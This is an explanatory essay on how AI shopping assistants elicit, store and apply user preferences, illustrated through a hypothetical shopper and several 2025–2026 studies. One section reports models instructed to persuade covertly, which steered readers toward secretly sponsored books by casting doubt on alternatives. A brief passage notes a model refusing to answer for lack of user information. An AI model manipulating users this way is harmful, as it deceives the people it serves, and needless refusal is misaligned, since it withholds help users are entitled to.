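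Some of the simulated shoppers' ignorance is artificial. CoShop guesses what a shopper knows from past purchases instead of testing it. A feature counts as directly answerable only if the shopper has bought items with that feature at more than twice their rate in the catalogue. By this rule, 86 of the 100 clothes shoppers can't answer a question about price, though real people are usually better at knowing their budget. In one conversation, the shopper has no budget in mind, sees some dresses, and then realises that $40 is the limit.

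The software that interprets the assistant's questions also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of 50. It tended to miss features that a question was about, so some sensible questions wrongly got the answer "I don't know yet".

A bigger problem is that CoShop's target for clothes is the last thing the real customer bought, and it treats every feature of that item as wanted. One shopper begins by asking for a simple dress, "nothing too fussy", but the target has a frilled collar and puff sleeves. GPT-5.2 sensibly asked whether it should rule out ruffles, but doing so would have excluded the target. A past purchase may also have been a mistake. If Ana had bought narrow boots last year and they had hurt her feet, CoShop would still record narrow as her preferred width.

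Requiring one exact item out of 37,570 is strict, since a shopper might be just as happy with a similar dress. Saracay and colleagues also report a measure that gives credit for near misses, on which GPT-5.2's clothes shoppers scored 92 out of 100. But random picks from an initial search scored 68, so this measure may be too generous.

The simulated shoppers never change their minds, which makes them easier to help than real people in that respect. Saracay and colleagues note this and argue that models that fail with such cooperative users would do worse with real ones. That holds for changes of mind, but the missing budgets and exact targets make the simulated shoppers harder to help. The drop from 94.3% to 27.6% is therefore weak evidence of how often assistants fail real shoppers, and newer models have since replaced the GPT and Claude versions tested. The transcripts and the comparison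 between kinds of feature are more useful.

CoPref also differs oddly from the research behind it. The target fixes a CoPref user's preferences before the conversation starts, so the assistant can only reveal them or fail to. These preferences are closer to Simonson's dormant preferences than to ones formed during the conversation. Because they are fixed, the assistant also can't talk a CoPref user into wanting the wrong thing.

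### When helping becomes steering

When an assistant explains boot width to Ana, it makes her care about width. It also decides which consequences to mention and which boots to show her. Usually this is what she needs, but the same conversation gives a seller, or a careless model, a chance to shape what she ends up wanting.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how strong this influence can be. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, believing they would receive it. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, at random, so the sponsored books were no better or worse suited to the reader than the others. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

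| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

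The chat format on its own made little difference, and the gap between the first two rows could be chance. Instructing the models to persuade made a large difference, and the five models did not differ significantly. Labels barely helped, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could also be chance. Accuracy is low mostly because the researchers scored people who noticed no bias as zero. Most people who did notice some bias in the openly persuasive chat could name the right book.

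Raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly were the tactics most closely associated with success. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than those of the rest. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the link may not be causal, but it is consistent with CoShop, where shoppers couldn't recognise a good item when the assistant left out what mattered about it. A persuasive model can exploit this by leaving out what matters about every product except the one it is promoting.

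Afterwards, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. But most people took the dollar, so it could also mean that few felt strongly about any of the books. Either way, an assistant's maker can't use a user's contentment with a preference to show that it is the user's own. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

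The study covered one cheap product and one short session, and its models were instructed to persuade, so it is weaker evidence about assistants without that instruction. In the neutral chat, where models weren't told to favour sponsored books, they didn't. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so any preference the models had of their own, such as for famous authors, would have cancelled out.

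Good intentions don't remove the problem. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) sets up two randomised studies of whether explanations written by a model can move shoppers towards greener products. For most people, sustainability is a credence feature, meaning they can't verify it even after using the product, so they depend on the explanation and have little to check it against. By contrast, if an assistant talks Ana into the wrong width, she will find out on her first long walk.

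To avoid favouring one option, an assistant can describe them all by the same features and at similar length. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user's request for a similar comparison, about thirty tokens (word fragments) long, defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table makes it harder to praise one boot at length and dismiss the next in a line. It can still omit a relevant feature, so the assistant has to include a column for width even when its top-ranked boot comes in only one width.

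The assistant should also explain width and ask about Ana's shoes before it names a boot, so that her answer can't be a reaction to a sales pitch. It should give the drawbacks of both a loose fit and a tight one. A pitch such as "Serious hikers choose wide boots, and this pair is a favourite" would get her to state a preference too, and CoShop's simulated shopper couldn't distinguish it from a balanced explanation.

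## Recording preferences and keeping the record current

Suppose Ana says that her everyday shoes always feel tight, and she buys a wide pair of boots. In November she comes back for winter boots, and the assistant starts from whatever it kept from the first conversation. If it kept too little, she has to explain her fit problem again. She may not get the chance to explain if it kept something wrong, because it will act on the mistake without asking.

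### What each form of record loses

| Form | What the assistant keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Saved sentences | One short statement per fact, such as "does not want leather" | The reason, the occasion and how firmly she meant it, unless the sentence happens to include them |
| Running summary | A few paragraphs that a model rewrites as it learns more | Her exact words, and often which conversation a claim came from |
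| Labelled fields | Each preference, with separate entries for strength, scope and dates | Anything without a field of its own, such as the fact that she hesitated |
| Raw history | Everything she typed | Nothing, but the model has to find and reconcile the relevant lines every time |

Preferences saved as separate sentences can contradict each other for months. A model that writes a running summary can resolve the contradiction because it processes both remarks. But each time it rewrites the summary, it may change "never" to "prefers", and nobody can detect the change later unless the summary links to what Ana typed.

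Raw history avoids that problem, but it grows without limit and includes remarks she took back five minutes later. Labelled fields are short and easy to search, but a language model usually has to fill them in. If it labels a mild liking as a hard constraint, that label looks as authoritative as a correct one.

An assistant can combine these forms by recording preferences in labelled fields and linking each entry to the sentence it came from. The record would stay short, and Ana or a later model could still check it against her own words.

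### Ana's record in full

Here is what the assistant could have stored after the conversation about boots, with invented dates.

| Value | Strength | Scope | Source | Date | Expires | Confirmed by Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most $150 with delivery | Hard | Ana, this pair of boots | She stated it | 12 April 2026 | When she buys | Yes |
| No leather | Hard | Ana, hiking boots; other goods unknown | She stated it | 12 April 2026 | No date | Yes, for boots |
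| Brown | Soft | Ana, this pair of boots | She stated it | 12 April 2026 | When she buys | No |
| Waterproof | Hard | Ana, the May trip | Inferred from "wet trip" | 12 April 2026 | 31 May 2026 | No |
| Wide fit | Hard | Ana, all footwear | Inferred from her tight everyday shoes | 12 April 2026 | No date | No |
| Looking for hiking boots | Unknown | Her brother | Her question | 9 November 2025 | When he buys | No |

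A flat note such as "likes brown leather-free boots" leaves out the budget, the waterproofing, the width and the brother. It also uses "likes" for both remaining conditions, so the colour she would happily give up seems as important as the material she ruled out.

If Ana later asks for shoes to wear to a wedding, the note makes the assistant more likely to suggest brown, which she only wanted for one pair of boots. If she asks for a belt, the note doesn't show whether leather is acceptable. With the full record, the assistant would see "other goods unknown" and know to ask. The note also has no date or source, so a guess from three years ago looks the same as something she said last week.

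Ordinary software can act on fields before the language model reads anything. It can send 150 to the shop's price filter, drop the waterproofing entry after 31 May and leave the brother out of any search for Ana. If the preferences are written as sentences, the model has to work all this out each time. A strength field helps most when a separate program enforces it, since in a prompt "hard" has no more force than "must".

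Filling in the last column takes effort from Ana, and reading six entries back to her would be tedious. As with any other question, the assistant can ask only when her answer could change a later choice. It's worth asking whether she avoids leather in everything, but probably not whether she really likes brown.

### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

Real records have been closer to the flat note. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's saved memories. The data came from 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and donated them. Sixty-five of the users had at least one entry. The data also included the message that triggered each entry, so the researchers could compare what ChatGPT stored with what the person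 had typed.

Only 84 entries (4%) followed an explicit request, and ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for trigger words such as "remember" and "add to memory". The trigger words they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 people mainly used another language, so the search may have missed some requests. Even so, ChatGPT almost certainly created most of the entries without being asked. A user who never asks for a record therefore probably has one anyway, and may never have confirmed any of it.

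About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names, and 7% contained data in the law's more protected categories, most often health. For 35% of participants, at least one entry contained information about their health. OpenAI said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its agreement with human annotators averaged 74% on a sample of 100 entries.

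The study also found psychological information in 52% of the entries. Some of it is intimate. One entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions, and another noted that marijuana helps the user slow down. But 73% of the entries with psychological information fall under "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so "does not want leather" would count too. Roughly 38% of all entries recorded a desire, and an assistant can't personalise much without storing those.

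### How faithful the entries were

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what users said. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also occur somewhere in the user's full history. Long histories contain most common words, so a high overlap proves little. Because the history also includes earlier memories, one mistaken memory can count as evidence for the next. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

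An LLM judge with access to the full history produced a more useful result. It classified 77% of the entries as direct statements or paraphrases of what users had said, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the "unsupported" ratings were wrong because the judge wasn't given the uploaded files. For example, one person uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT stored a name that appeared nowhere in the message.

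The weakly supported entries show how an assistant can record a request as a preference. One user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user might have been making a playlist for somebody else. An assistant making the same kind of inference would record Ana's question about her brother as "User is looking for hiking boots."

The judge checked whether each entry had support in the history, but not whether ChatGPT had left out something that mattered. In another case, the user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy during the day. Dash and colleagues quote the entry as saying that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". The judge called this a logical inference, although it leaves out his budget. "Likes brown leather-free boots" would also do well on this scale, since Ana did say she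 wanted everything it lists.

### Stopping an entry before ChatGPT writes it

Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that would check a message before the user sends it. A smaller open model predicts what ChatGPT would save from the message, warns the user if the prediction is sensitive and suggests different wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The best version's predictions had an average similarity of 0.70 to the entries ChatGPT actually saved, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning.

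The researchers tried two versions of the rewording tool on about 36 messages. By their own ratings, the new wording revealed less about the user in 96% of cases with one version and 100% with the other. The answers stayed useful in 91% and 87% of cases, respectively. However, the researchers didn't test whether ChatGPT saved less after receiving the new wording.

The tool is useful for facts that a user wants the assistant to forget, but counterproductive for preferences she wants it to remember. If Ana replaced "I need wide boots" with "Which boots come in a wide fit?", she would get a good answer in April but have to tell the assistant again in November that she needs a wide fit.

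### Keeping track during one conversation

A record can go out of date before the conversation ends. *RealWorldShop* tests this with simulated shoppers whose hidden profiles sort their needs into hard, soft and negotiable. A shopper might ask for "something useful for my kitchen", then mention that the kitchen is small, reject an oversized appliance, change the budget and finally ask for several items that work together. The assistant has up to 30 replies and a catalogue of 3.28 million real products. Kimi K2.6 plays the shopper, and GPT-5.5 scores the conversation.

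On a scale from 0 to 2, seven general-purpose models averaged 1.37 for asking about missing information but only 0.78 for state tracking, which means retaining the needs, limits and rejections the shopper had already revealed. On average, 54% of their sessions ended in a usable purchase decision. GPT-5 did best with 71%.

In sessions that shoppers gave up on early, the assistants' questions scored only slightly lower than in other sessions (1.25 against 1.43), but their state tracking scored far lower (0.23 against 0.98). The shoppers had answered the questions, and the assistants then lost or ignored the answers. The judge saw how each conversation ended before scoring it, which may have widened the gap.

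The benchmark paper also introduces an assistant that keeps a written record during the session. The record lists what the shopper is after, which parts of the task are still active, the current limits, confirmed preferences and rejected products. The assistant also marks earlier conclusions as stale when something they depended on changes. If the shopper cuts the budget, for example, products chosen under the old budget no longer count as settled. Three other modules use this record to choose the next action, search the catalogue and block answers that conflict with the shopper's latest limits.

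| System (all use Qwen3.5-27B) | State tracking (0–2) | Updating limits (0–2) | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.58 | 0.57 | 55% |
| Extra training | 0.92 | 0.93 | 65% |
| Extra training and every module except the written state | 1.02 | 0.87 | 61% |
| All modules, no extra training | 1.08 | 1.19 | 71% |
| All modules and extra training | 1.45 | 1.34 | 82% |

All five versions could read the whole conversation, so having the raw history was not enough. Without the written state, the other three modules didn't raise the success rate above that of training alone. The fall from 82% to 61% probably exaggerates the written state's contribution, because the other modules rely on it and may break when it is missing. The team that built the test also designed the assistant around weaknesses the test had revealed, and every shopper was simulated.

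The written state and its companion modules helped when shoppers changed their minds. After a shopper changed a limit, the full system succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 55% for the version with only a prompt. When a new request overrode a long-standing preference, the rates were 75% and 51%.

In this system, a newly stated limit always takes priority over a long-term preference. That is sensible within one session, since if Ana usually prefers brown boots but asks for black ones this time, she should see black ones. An assistant with lasting memory also has to decide whether her preference for brown has permanently changed.

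### From saved notes to a background summary

ChatGPT's memory has taken three forms since April 2024. At first, ChatGPT saved notes during a conversation. OpenAI says the system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The 96% figure from Dash and colleagues suggests that users' plain statements about themselves often served as cues too. The notes became outdated because nothing updated them when the user's life changed.

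In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and selects what to keep. Saving a detail no longer depends on the user mentioning it at the right moment. For the first year, dreaming ran alongside the saved notes. A new version took over in June 2026, starting with paying subscribers in the United States. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it writes a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of keeping a list of separate facts as the old system did. Updating summaries for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI had to cut the computing power per free user to about a fifth before offering them the new version.

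OpenAI measures memory with three tests:

- Carrying context forward means using facts from earlier chats. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT has to recommend a flash trigger that fits the camera and housing it already knows about.
- Following preferences means, for example, that a vegetarian who asks for help with meal preparation gets vegetarian suggestions.
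- Staying current means taking the passage of time into account. Once the user has flown home from Singapore, a request for takeaway food should not bring up restaurants in Singapore.

The Decoder reports OpenAI's scores, in which success at carrying context forward rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the 2026 system. Success at following preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, and success at staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

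These are large gains, but the 2026 system still failed about a quarter of the prompts that depended on time and slightly more of those that depended on a preference. OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself and describes them mainly through examples, so the scores are better evidence of progress between versions than of how often ChatGPT gets an ordinary user's preferences right.

One of OpenAI's success stories shows what the tests can miss. It describes a traveller who prefers hotels with strong air conditioning. In the sample answer, ChatGPT calls air conditioning "the hard gate" for choosing a hotel and describes the traveller's requirement as "unusually strict". Perhaps the traveller had used firmer words in an earlier chat. Otherwise, ChatGPT has turned a preference into a strict requirement, which would rule out a good hotel with average cooling. A test that checks only whether the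 answer reflects the preference would pass it in either case.

### When entries expire or disagree

The old notes could also conflict with one another. The technology news site Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of a user with two saved memories, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". OpenAI calls this a contradiction, but both statements can be true. The sprain interrupts training for some weeks, and the user may still plan to run the marathon. If the assistant deletes the older note, it forgets the marathon, but if it keeps both without dates, it may suggest a long run before the ankle has healed.

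What looks like a conflict can call for quite different changes to the record. Each of these remarks from Ana appears to clash with something in her table:

| Ana's new remark | What has changed | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't mind leather any more." | Her preference | End the old entry and store the new one with today's date |
| "Show me leather boots for my brother." | The person | Leave her own entry alone |
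| "I could go to $160 for this pair." | One limit, on one occasion | Raise the budget for this purchase only |
| "I've hurt my ankle, so I'm not hiking until June." | The timing of the trip | Move the waterproofing entry's expiry date and keep the rest |

An assistant that always follows the latest remark will handle the first remark correctly but wrongly infer from the second that Ana wants leather boots. To tell these cases apart, it needs information on whom each entry concerns and how long that entry applies.

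Some entries go out of date at a predictable time. OpenAI's system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This is better than deleting the entry, because the trip may still be useful when the user asks for somewhere new to go. Under the simpler rules for the older saved notes, as Dash and colleagues describe them, ChatGPT was not supposed to store short-lived facts unless the user explicitly asked. This avoids some stale entries, but it would also have excluded Ana's May trip, and with it the reason she needed waterproof boots, unless she had asked ChatGPT to remember the trip.

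Other preferences end without the user mentioning it. Ana might stop avoiding leather one day and never think to tell a shopping assistant. The assistant couldn't have set the right expiry date in advance, and a fixed limit of, say, a year would make it forget a vegan's lifelong rule. It's better to use the date an entry was recorded to decide when to check. If the entry is old and a mistake would matter, the assistant can ask, "In April you didn't want leather boots. Is that still right?" Until she answers, it should keep to the ban, since leaving out boots she would now accept does less harm than selling her something she objects to.

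### Reading, correcting and deleting the record

Ana is the best judge of whether her record is right, provided she can see it. ChatGPT now shows a memory summary, and according to OpenAI's help page, she can type a correction or highlight a passage to correct. Below a personalised answer, she may also find a list of sources, such as an old chat or an email, and can mark any of them as not relevant.

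OpenAI describes the summary as high-level and warns that it may omit details, and the source list may not show everything that shaped an answer. Ana can correct a mistake she finds, but she can't be sure she has found them all. Claude's users, by contrast, can open and edit its memory files directly. ChatGPT's older list of saved memories works more like this, and some users can still switch back to it.

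Deletion is more complicated than correction, because the same fact can sit in several places.

| What Ana does in ChatGPT | What happens | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT brings the fact up less often | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | The chat where she mentioned it, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
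| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves her history | Any separate saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and her saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the summary goes, and memory stops | Her past chats |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to it | Conversations that already used its content |

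To remove one fact completely, Ana has to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, then check the summary, her other chats (including archived ones), her files and any connected apps. If she turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from the remaining chats, so an error she thought she had erased could return. When an entry is partly right, a correction such as "I avoid leather in boots, but belts are fine" is probably safer than deletion, because ChatGPT then has accurate information to use.

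She can also keep some things out of the record from the start. To ask about boots for her brother, she could open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized", so that ChatGPT neither applies her preferences to him nor stores his as hers. She has to choose this before the conversation begins. If she later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and ChatGPT may use it to personalise her future answers.

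## Making remembered preferences change the answer

Suppose Ana's record is correct and she asks for a second pair of hiking boots, this time for rocky paths. The assistant recommends a leather pair. When she then asks, "Do I avoid leather?", it replies that in April she ruled out leather for hiking boots.

Both replies can come from the same memory. Her question contains the word "leather", so a search of her record finds the right entry, and the model only has to repeat it. Her request mentions boots and rocks, so the search may miss that entry. Even with the ban in its context, the model has to connect the ban to the request and drop the popular leather boots it would otherwise suggest.

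### How a preference fades during a conversation

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built a test called PrefEval around requests that invite this mistake. It pairs 1,000 preferences with later requests on 20 everyday topics. In one example, a user dislikes jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans, where the obvious answer includes jazz clubs. Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 pairs:

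- The user states it in one sentence.
- The user reveals it by accepting or rejecting options that the assistant offers.
- The user lets it slip in one sentence of a longer conversation about something else.

The researchers put unrelated exchanges from real chats between the preference and the request. The models could still read the whole conversation. Without help, models followed about 80% of plainly stated preferences when the request came straight away, but fewer than 30% after five unrelated exchanges. After ten, most models followed fewer than 10%.

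They still had at least some of the information. When given four possible answers, only one of which suited the user, six models picked the right one 42–74% of the time in conversations of about the same length, compared with 25% for guessing. Seeing the jazz club listed next to the alternatives probably makes the preference hard to miss.

The cheapest remedy was a reminder, one sentence telling the model to consider the user's stated preferences without repeating them. These are the results for restaurant requests:

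| Model | 10 exchanges, no help | 10 exchanges, reminder | 300 exchanges, no help | 300 exchanges, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten exchanges, Gemini nearly always found and followed the preference when reminded to, but seldom did so without a reminder. After 300 exchanges, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude. Only o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, still succeeded.

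Most models did best with retrieval, which here meant copying into the prompt the earlier exchanges most similar to the request. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer was less effective than the one-sentence reminder. The remedies also had side effects. Some models invented preferences, and some named the right preference but then recommended something that violated it. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer on the grounds that it knew too little about the user.

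Fine-tuning can make the reminder unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues collected answers that a small model, Mistral-7B, had written with a reminder, then trained the same model to give them without one. On topics it had not seen in training, the model followed preferences better than it had with retrieval. Training with ten unrelated exchanges between the preference and the question also helped in conversations of 70 exchanges.

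Oddly, models followed the first preference more often when the user also mentioned others, even conflicting ones. The researchers suspect that mentioning several preferences draws more attention to all of them.

### Testing recall and use on the same preference

A bad answer in PrefEval doesn't show whether the model overlooked the preference or couldn't find it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark, KnowAct, that gives assistants two tests on each of 1,000 preferences, 20 for each of 50 invented users.

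The recall test is a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The behaviour test is an ordinary request whose answer should reflect the preference, such as a request to plan a spring picnic. An LLM judge compares the answer with one the same model wrote without any memory. The answer passes if it takes the allergy into account in a way the no-memory answer doesn't. The utilisation rate is the share of recalled preferences that also pass the behaviour test.

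Each preference appears at three levels of directness. At the explicit level, the user says she gets hay fever every spring. At the incidental level, she asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and meeting at a tea house instead of the park. At the inferential level, she describes watery eyes on windy days near blossoms and asks for tablets that won't make her sleepy, but never mentions an allergy.

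Four of the 16 systems are models that read the user's whole history, about 30,000 tokens. The other 12 are search or memory systems that select or condense the history and use GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. Mem0, the best of the 12, extracts short facts from conversations and looks up the relevant ones for each request.

| System | Recalled: explicit | Recalled: incidental | Recalled: inferential | Utilisation: explicit | Utilisation: incidental | Utilisation: inferential |
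|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 84% | 9% | 11% | 20% | 12% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 98% | 31% | 52% | 72% | 46% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99% | 37% | 61% | 38% | 29% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 100% | 56% | 81% | 72% | 47% | 52% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history | 99% | 49% | 80% | 82% | 51% | 62% |

Averaged over the three levels, Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's utilisation rate from 16.3% to 54.6%. The lower rate is close to what luck would produce. Without Mem0, the model passed the behaviour test for about 19% of the preferences it had recalled and about 16% of those it had not. It could pass without recalling a preference perhaps because any two answers to a request differ, and one may happen to suit the user better. With Mem0, it passed for 60% of the preferences it had recalled and 25% of those it had not. The model wrote better-fitting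 answers from a few extracted facts than from the full history that contained them.

The part of an assistant that most needs improvement depends on how plainly the user stated her preferences. With Mem0, GPT-4o-mini failed to recall only 23 of the 1,000 explicit preferences but ignored 273 that it could recall. At the incidental level, it failed to recall 691 and ignored 168 that it could recall. Applying preferences better would help a user who states them plainly, but if she only hints at them, the assistant first needs to record and retrieve them better.

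### Why passing mentions and health preferences did badly

Recall was usually worst at the incidental level, although the inferential level seems harder. Feng and colleagues explain that an inferential conversation stays close to the subject, so a search for allergies has more to match. An incidental detail comes up in a conversation about an email, and neither the user nor the assistant dwells on it. The exception was a search method that only matches words, which did slightly worse at the inferential level because the words it could match are often missing there.

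The data may exaggerate the difference. GPT-5 wrote the inferential passages and was told that a perceptive reader must be able to work out the preference. The incidental passages came from an older dataset without that requirement. In one published excerpt, the only sign of a pollen allergy is that the user lingers indoors and takes his pipe outside in the cooler evening. Few people would infer an allergy from that, and even Claude recalled only 22% of incidental health preferences.

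Health preferences had the lowest utilisation rate in 11 of the 16 systems. GPT-4o-mini acted on only 10% of the explicit ones it recalled. Feng and colleagues suggest that these preferences take more reasoning to apply. An assistant needs little reasoning to recommend Thai food to someone who likes it, but it has to work out that a pollen allergy matters for a picnic.

The paper's own breakdown contradicts its claim that health came last in all systems. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had an average utilisation rate of 71.3% for health, its highest for any type of preference, and Gemini had 61.8%. All 11 systems in which health came last used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o. This fits the explanation about reasoning but suggests that stronger models have less trouble.

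KnowAct also simplifies the problem. Each preference appears in exactly one passage, and the researchers removed passages in which the user later changed the preference or asked the assistant to forget it. They argue that real histories are messier, so the gap between recall and use would be wider. That seems likely for people who change their minds, but a real user may also mention an allergy five times, which should help. The scores also depend on a judge, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* automatic judges were far more likely than people to choose answers that used memory.

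### What went wrong in 722 cases

With Mem0, the assistant passed the recall test but failed the behaviour test in 722 cases across the three levels. Feng and colleagues repeated each failed request with more help. They first added the original passage about the preference to the context. If the answer was then good, they classified the failure as one of retrieval, because the assistant could use the passage when it was provided. If the answer was still bad, they supplied the preference itself, for example "This user has a pollen allergy." They classified the failure as one of comprehension if the answer then improved, and as one of application if it did not.

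| Type of failure | Explicit (273 cases) | Incidental (168 cases) | Inferential (281 cases) | All 722 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |

Retrieval caused nearly half of the failures with explicit preferences. For example, a request for picnic ideas doesn't resemble a remark about hay fever, so the search missed the remark. The same search found it when the user asked about hay fever directly, because that question resembles the remark.

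"Comprehension" is a doubtful name for the largest group. At the explicit level, the user states the preference outright in a short conversation, so the model presumably understood it. It may only have failed to connect the preference with the request until the preference was presented alone as a statement about the user. At the other two levels, the model often had to infer the preference. A model that can't infer the allergy needs a clearer record, while one that overlooks it may only need the same fact in a more prominent place.

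### Giving the preference a prominent place

In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of a model overlooking retrieved preferences. They wrote histories for 20 software projects, each with a rule that the user mentions once in passing. In one project, the rule is that every public part of a service must limit how often people can call it. The user later asks for a password-reset function, which needs such a limit. The memory system retrieved the relevant session in all 20 cases, but GPT-4.1-mini broke the rule in 13. In the password case, it wrote the function without a limit, then suggested that the user consider adding one.

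The researchers then had a model pick out any standing rules from the retrieved text and put them in a labelled block at the top. In a new run, this raised the share of rules followed from 52.6% to 94.7%. When the model wrote a general summary instead, the share fell from 52.6% to 40.0%. In longer histories full of similar topics, the block raised the share from 42.1% to 78.9%, but the general summary alone raised it to 66.7%, so singling out the rules accounts for only part of that gain. With 20 cases, a single case changes the share by about five points.

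Another approach is to include the most important preferences every time, without searching for them. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps a short user profile in every conversation. On PrefEval, after ten unrelated exchanges, GPT-4o-mini followed 3.3% of preferences when given the full conversation, 13.1% when given retrieved passages and 60.5% with Leto. Zhao and colleagues had found retrieval much more effective, but they used other models and possibly other instructions.

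The preference reached the model in 84% of Leto's cases, judging by a rough word-matching test, and the model followed it in 64% of those. Chen and Paracha work for the cloud company DigitalOcean and were testing their own system. PrefEval gives each profile only one test preference, whereas a real profile would have to fit dozens into limited space. A profile that is always present can also influence answers to which it isn't relevant.

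### Finding the fault in Ana's case

A developer can use Feng and colleagues' method on a single complaint. The request should be one whose obvious answer breaks the rule, such as "Recommend durable boots for rocky paths." The developer should run each version several times, because an assistant that picks leather seven times in ten will get a single trial right three times in ten by chance. Here are some invented results for Ana:

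| Test | Good answers out of 10 | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Which materials do I avoid in hiking boots?" | 10 | The ban is in the record, and a direct question finds it |
| Make the request with memory off | 2 | How often the assistant avoids leather by luck |
| Make the request with normal memory | 3 | Memory makes almost no difference |
| Add Ana's conversation from April | 4 | Poor retrieval is not the main fault |
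| Replace it with "Ana does not want leather in hiking boots" | 9 | The model can follow the ban when it stands alone |

The jump comes in the last row, so this is what Feng and colleagues call a comprehension failure. The developer should store the ban as a plain statement in a labelled block of conditions that every boot must meet. Further work on the search would achieve little.

Other results would call for other repairs. If the assistant had failed the direct question, the developer would check whether the record contained the ban. If the April conversation had raised the score to nine, retrieval would be at fault, and the simplest repair would be to include hard constraints in every shopping request. If the plain statement had left the score at four, the model would be failing to apply a ban it had been given, and software should remove leather boots from the catalogue before the model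 chooses.

Ana stated her ban outright, and retrieval was the most common fault for explicit preferences in KnowAct. If the developer can view the failed answer's context, they can quickly check whether it included the ban.

### Whether newer models still do this

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so KnowAct's averages are weak evidence about the best assistants of late 2026. Claude 4.6 Sonnet already acted on about four-fifths of the explicit preferences it recalled, and newer models have since replaced it. But in OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory, the score for following preferences is still lower than the score for factual recall. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the preference score was 55.3% in 2025, about 13 points below factual recall. Both scores had risen by 2026, but they were still about 12 points apart. The two tests probably use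 different prompts, so the gap doesn't measure how often ChatGPT acts on the preferences it recalls.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three other recent models on preferences about how an assistant works, such as reply length and whether it asks before acting. Four simulated users revealed these preferences through their reactions over 99 sessions. The assistant then had to choose the right setting in new tasks.

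The models chose correctly 49.6% of the time without memory and 50.0% with Mem0. Random choices would have scored 45.2%. The three systems that searched for memories, including Mem0, supplied a usable preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases. An ordinary file of notes, which the assistant read in full, raised accuracy to 59.2%.

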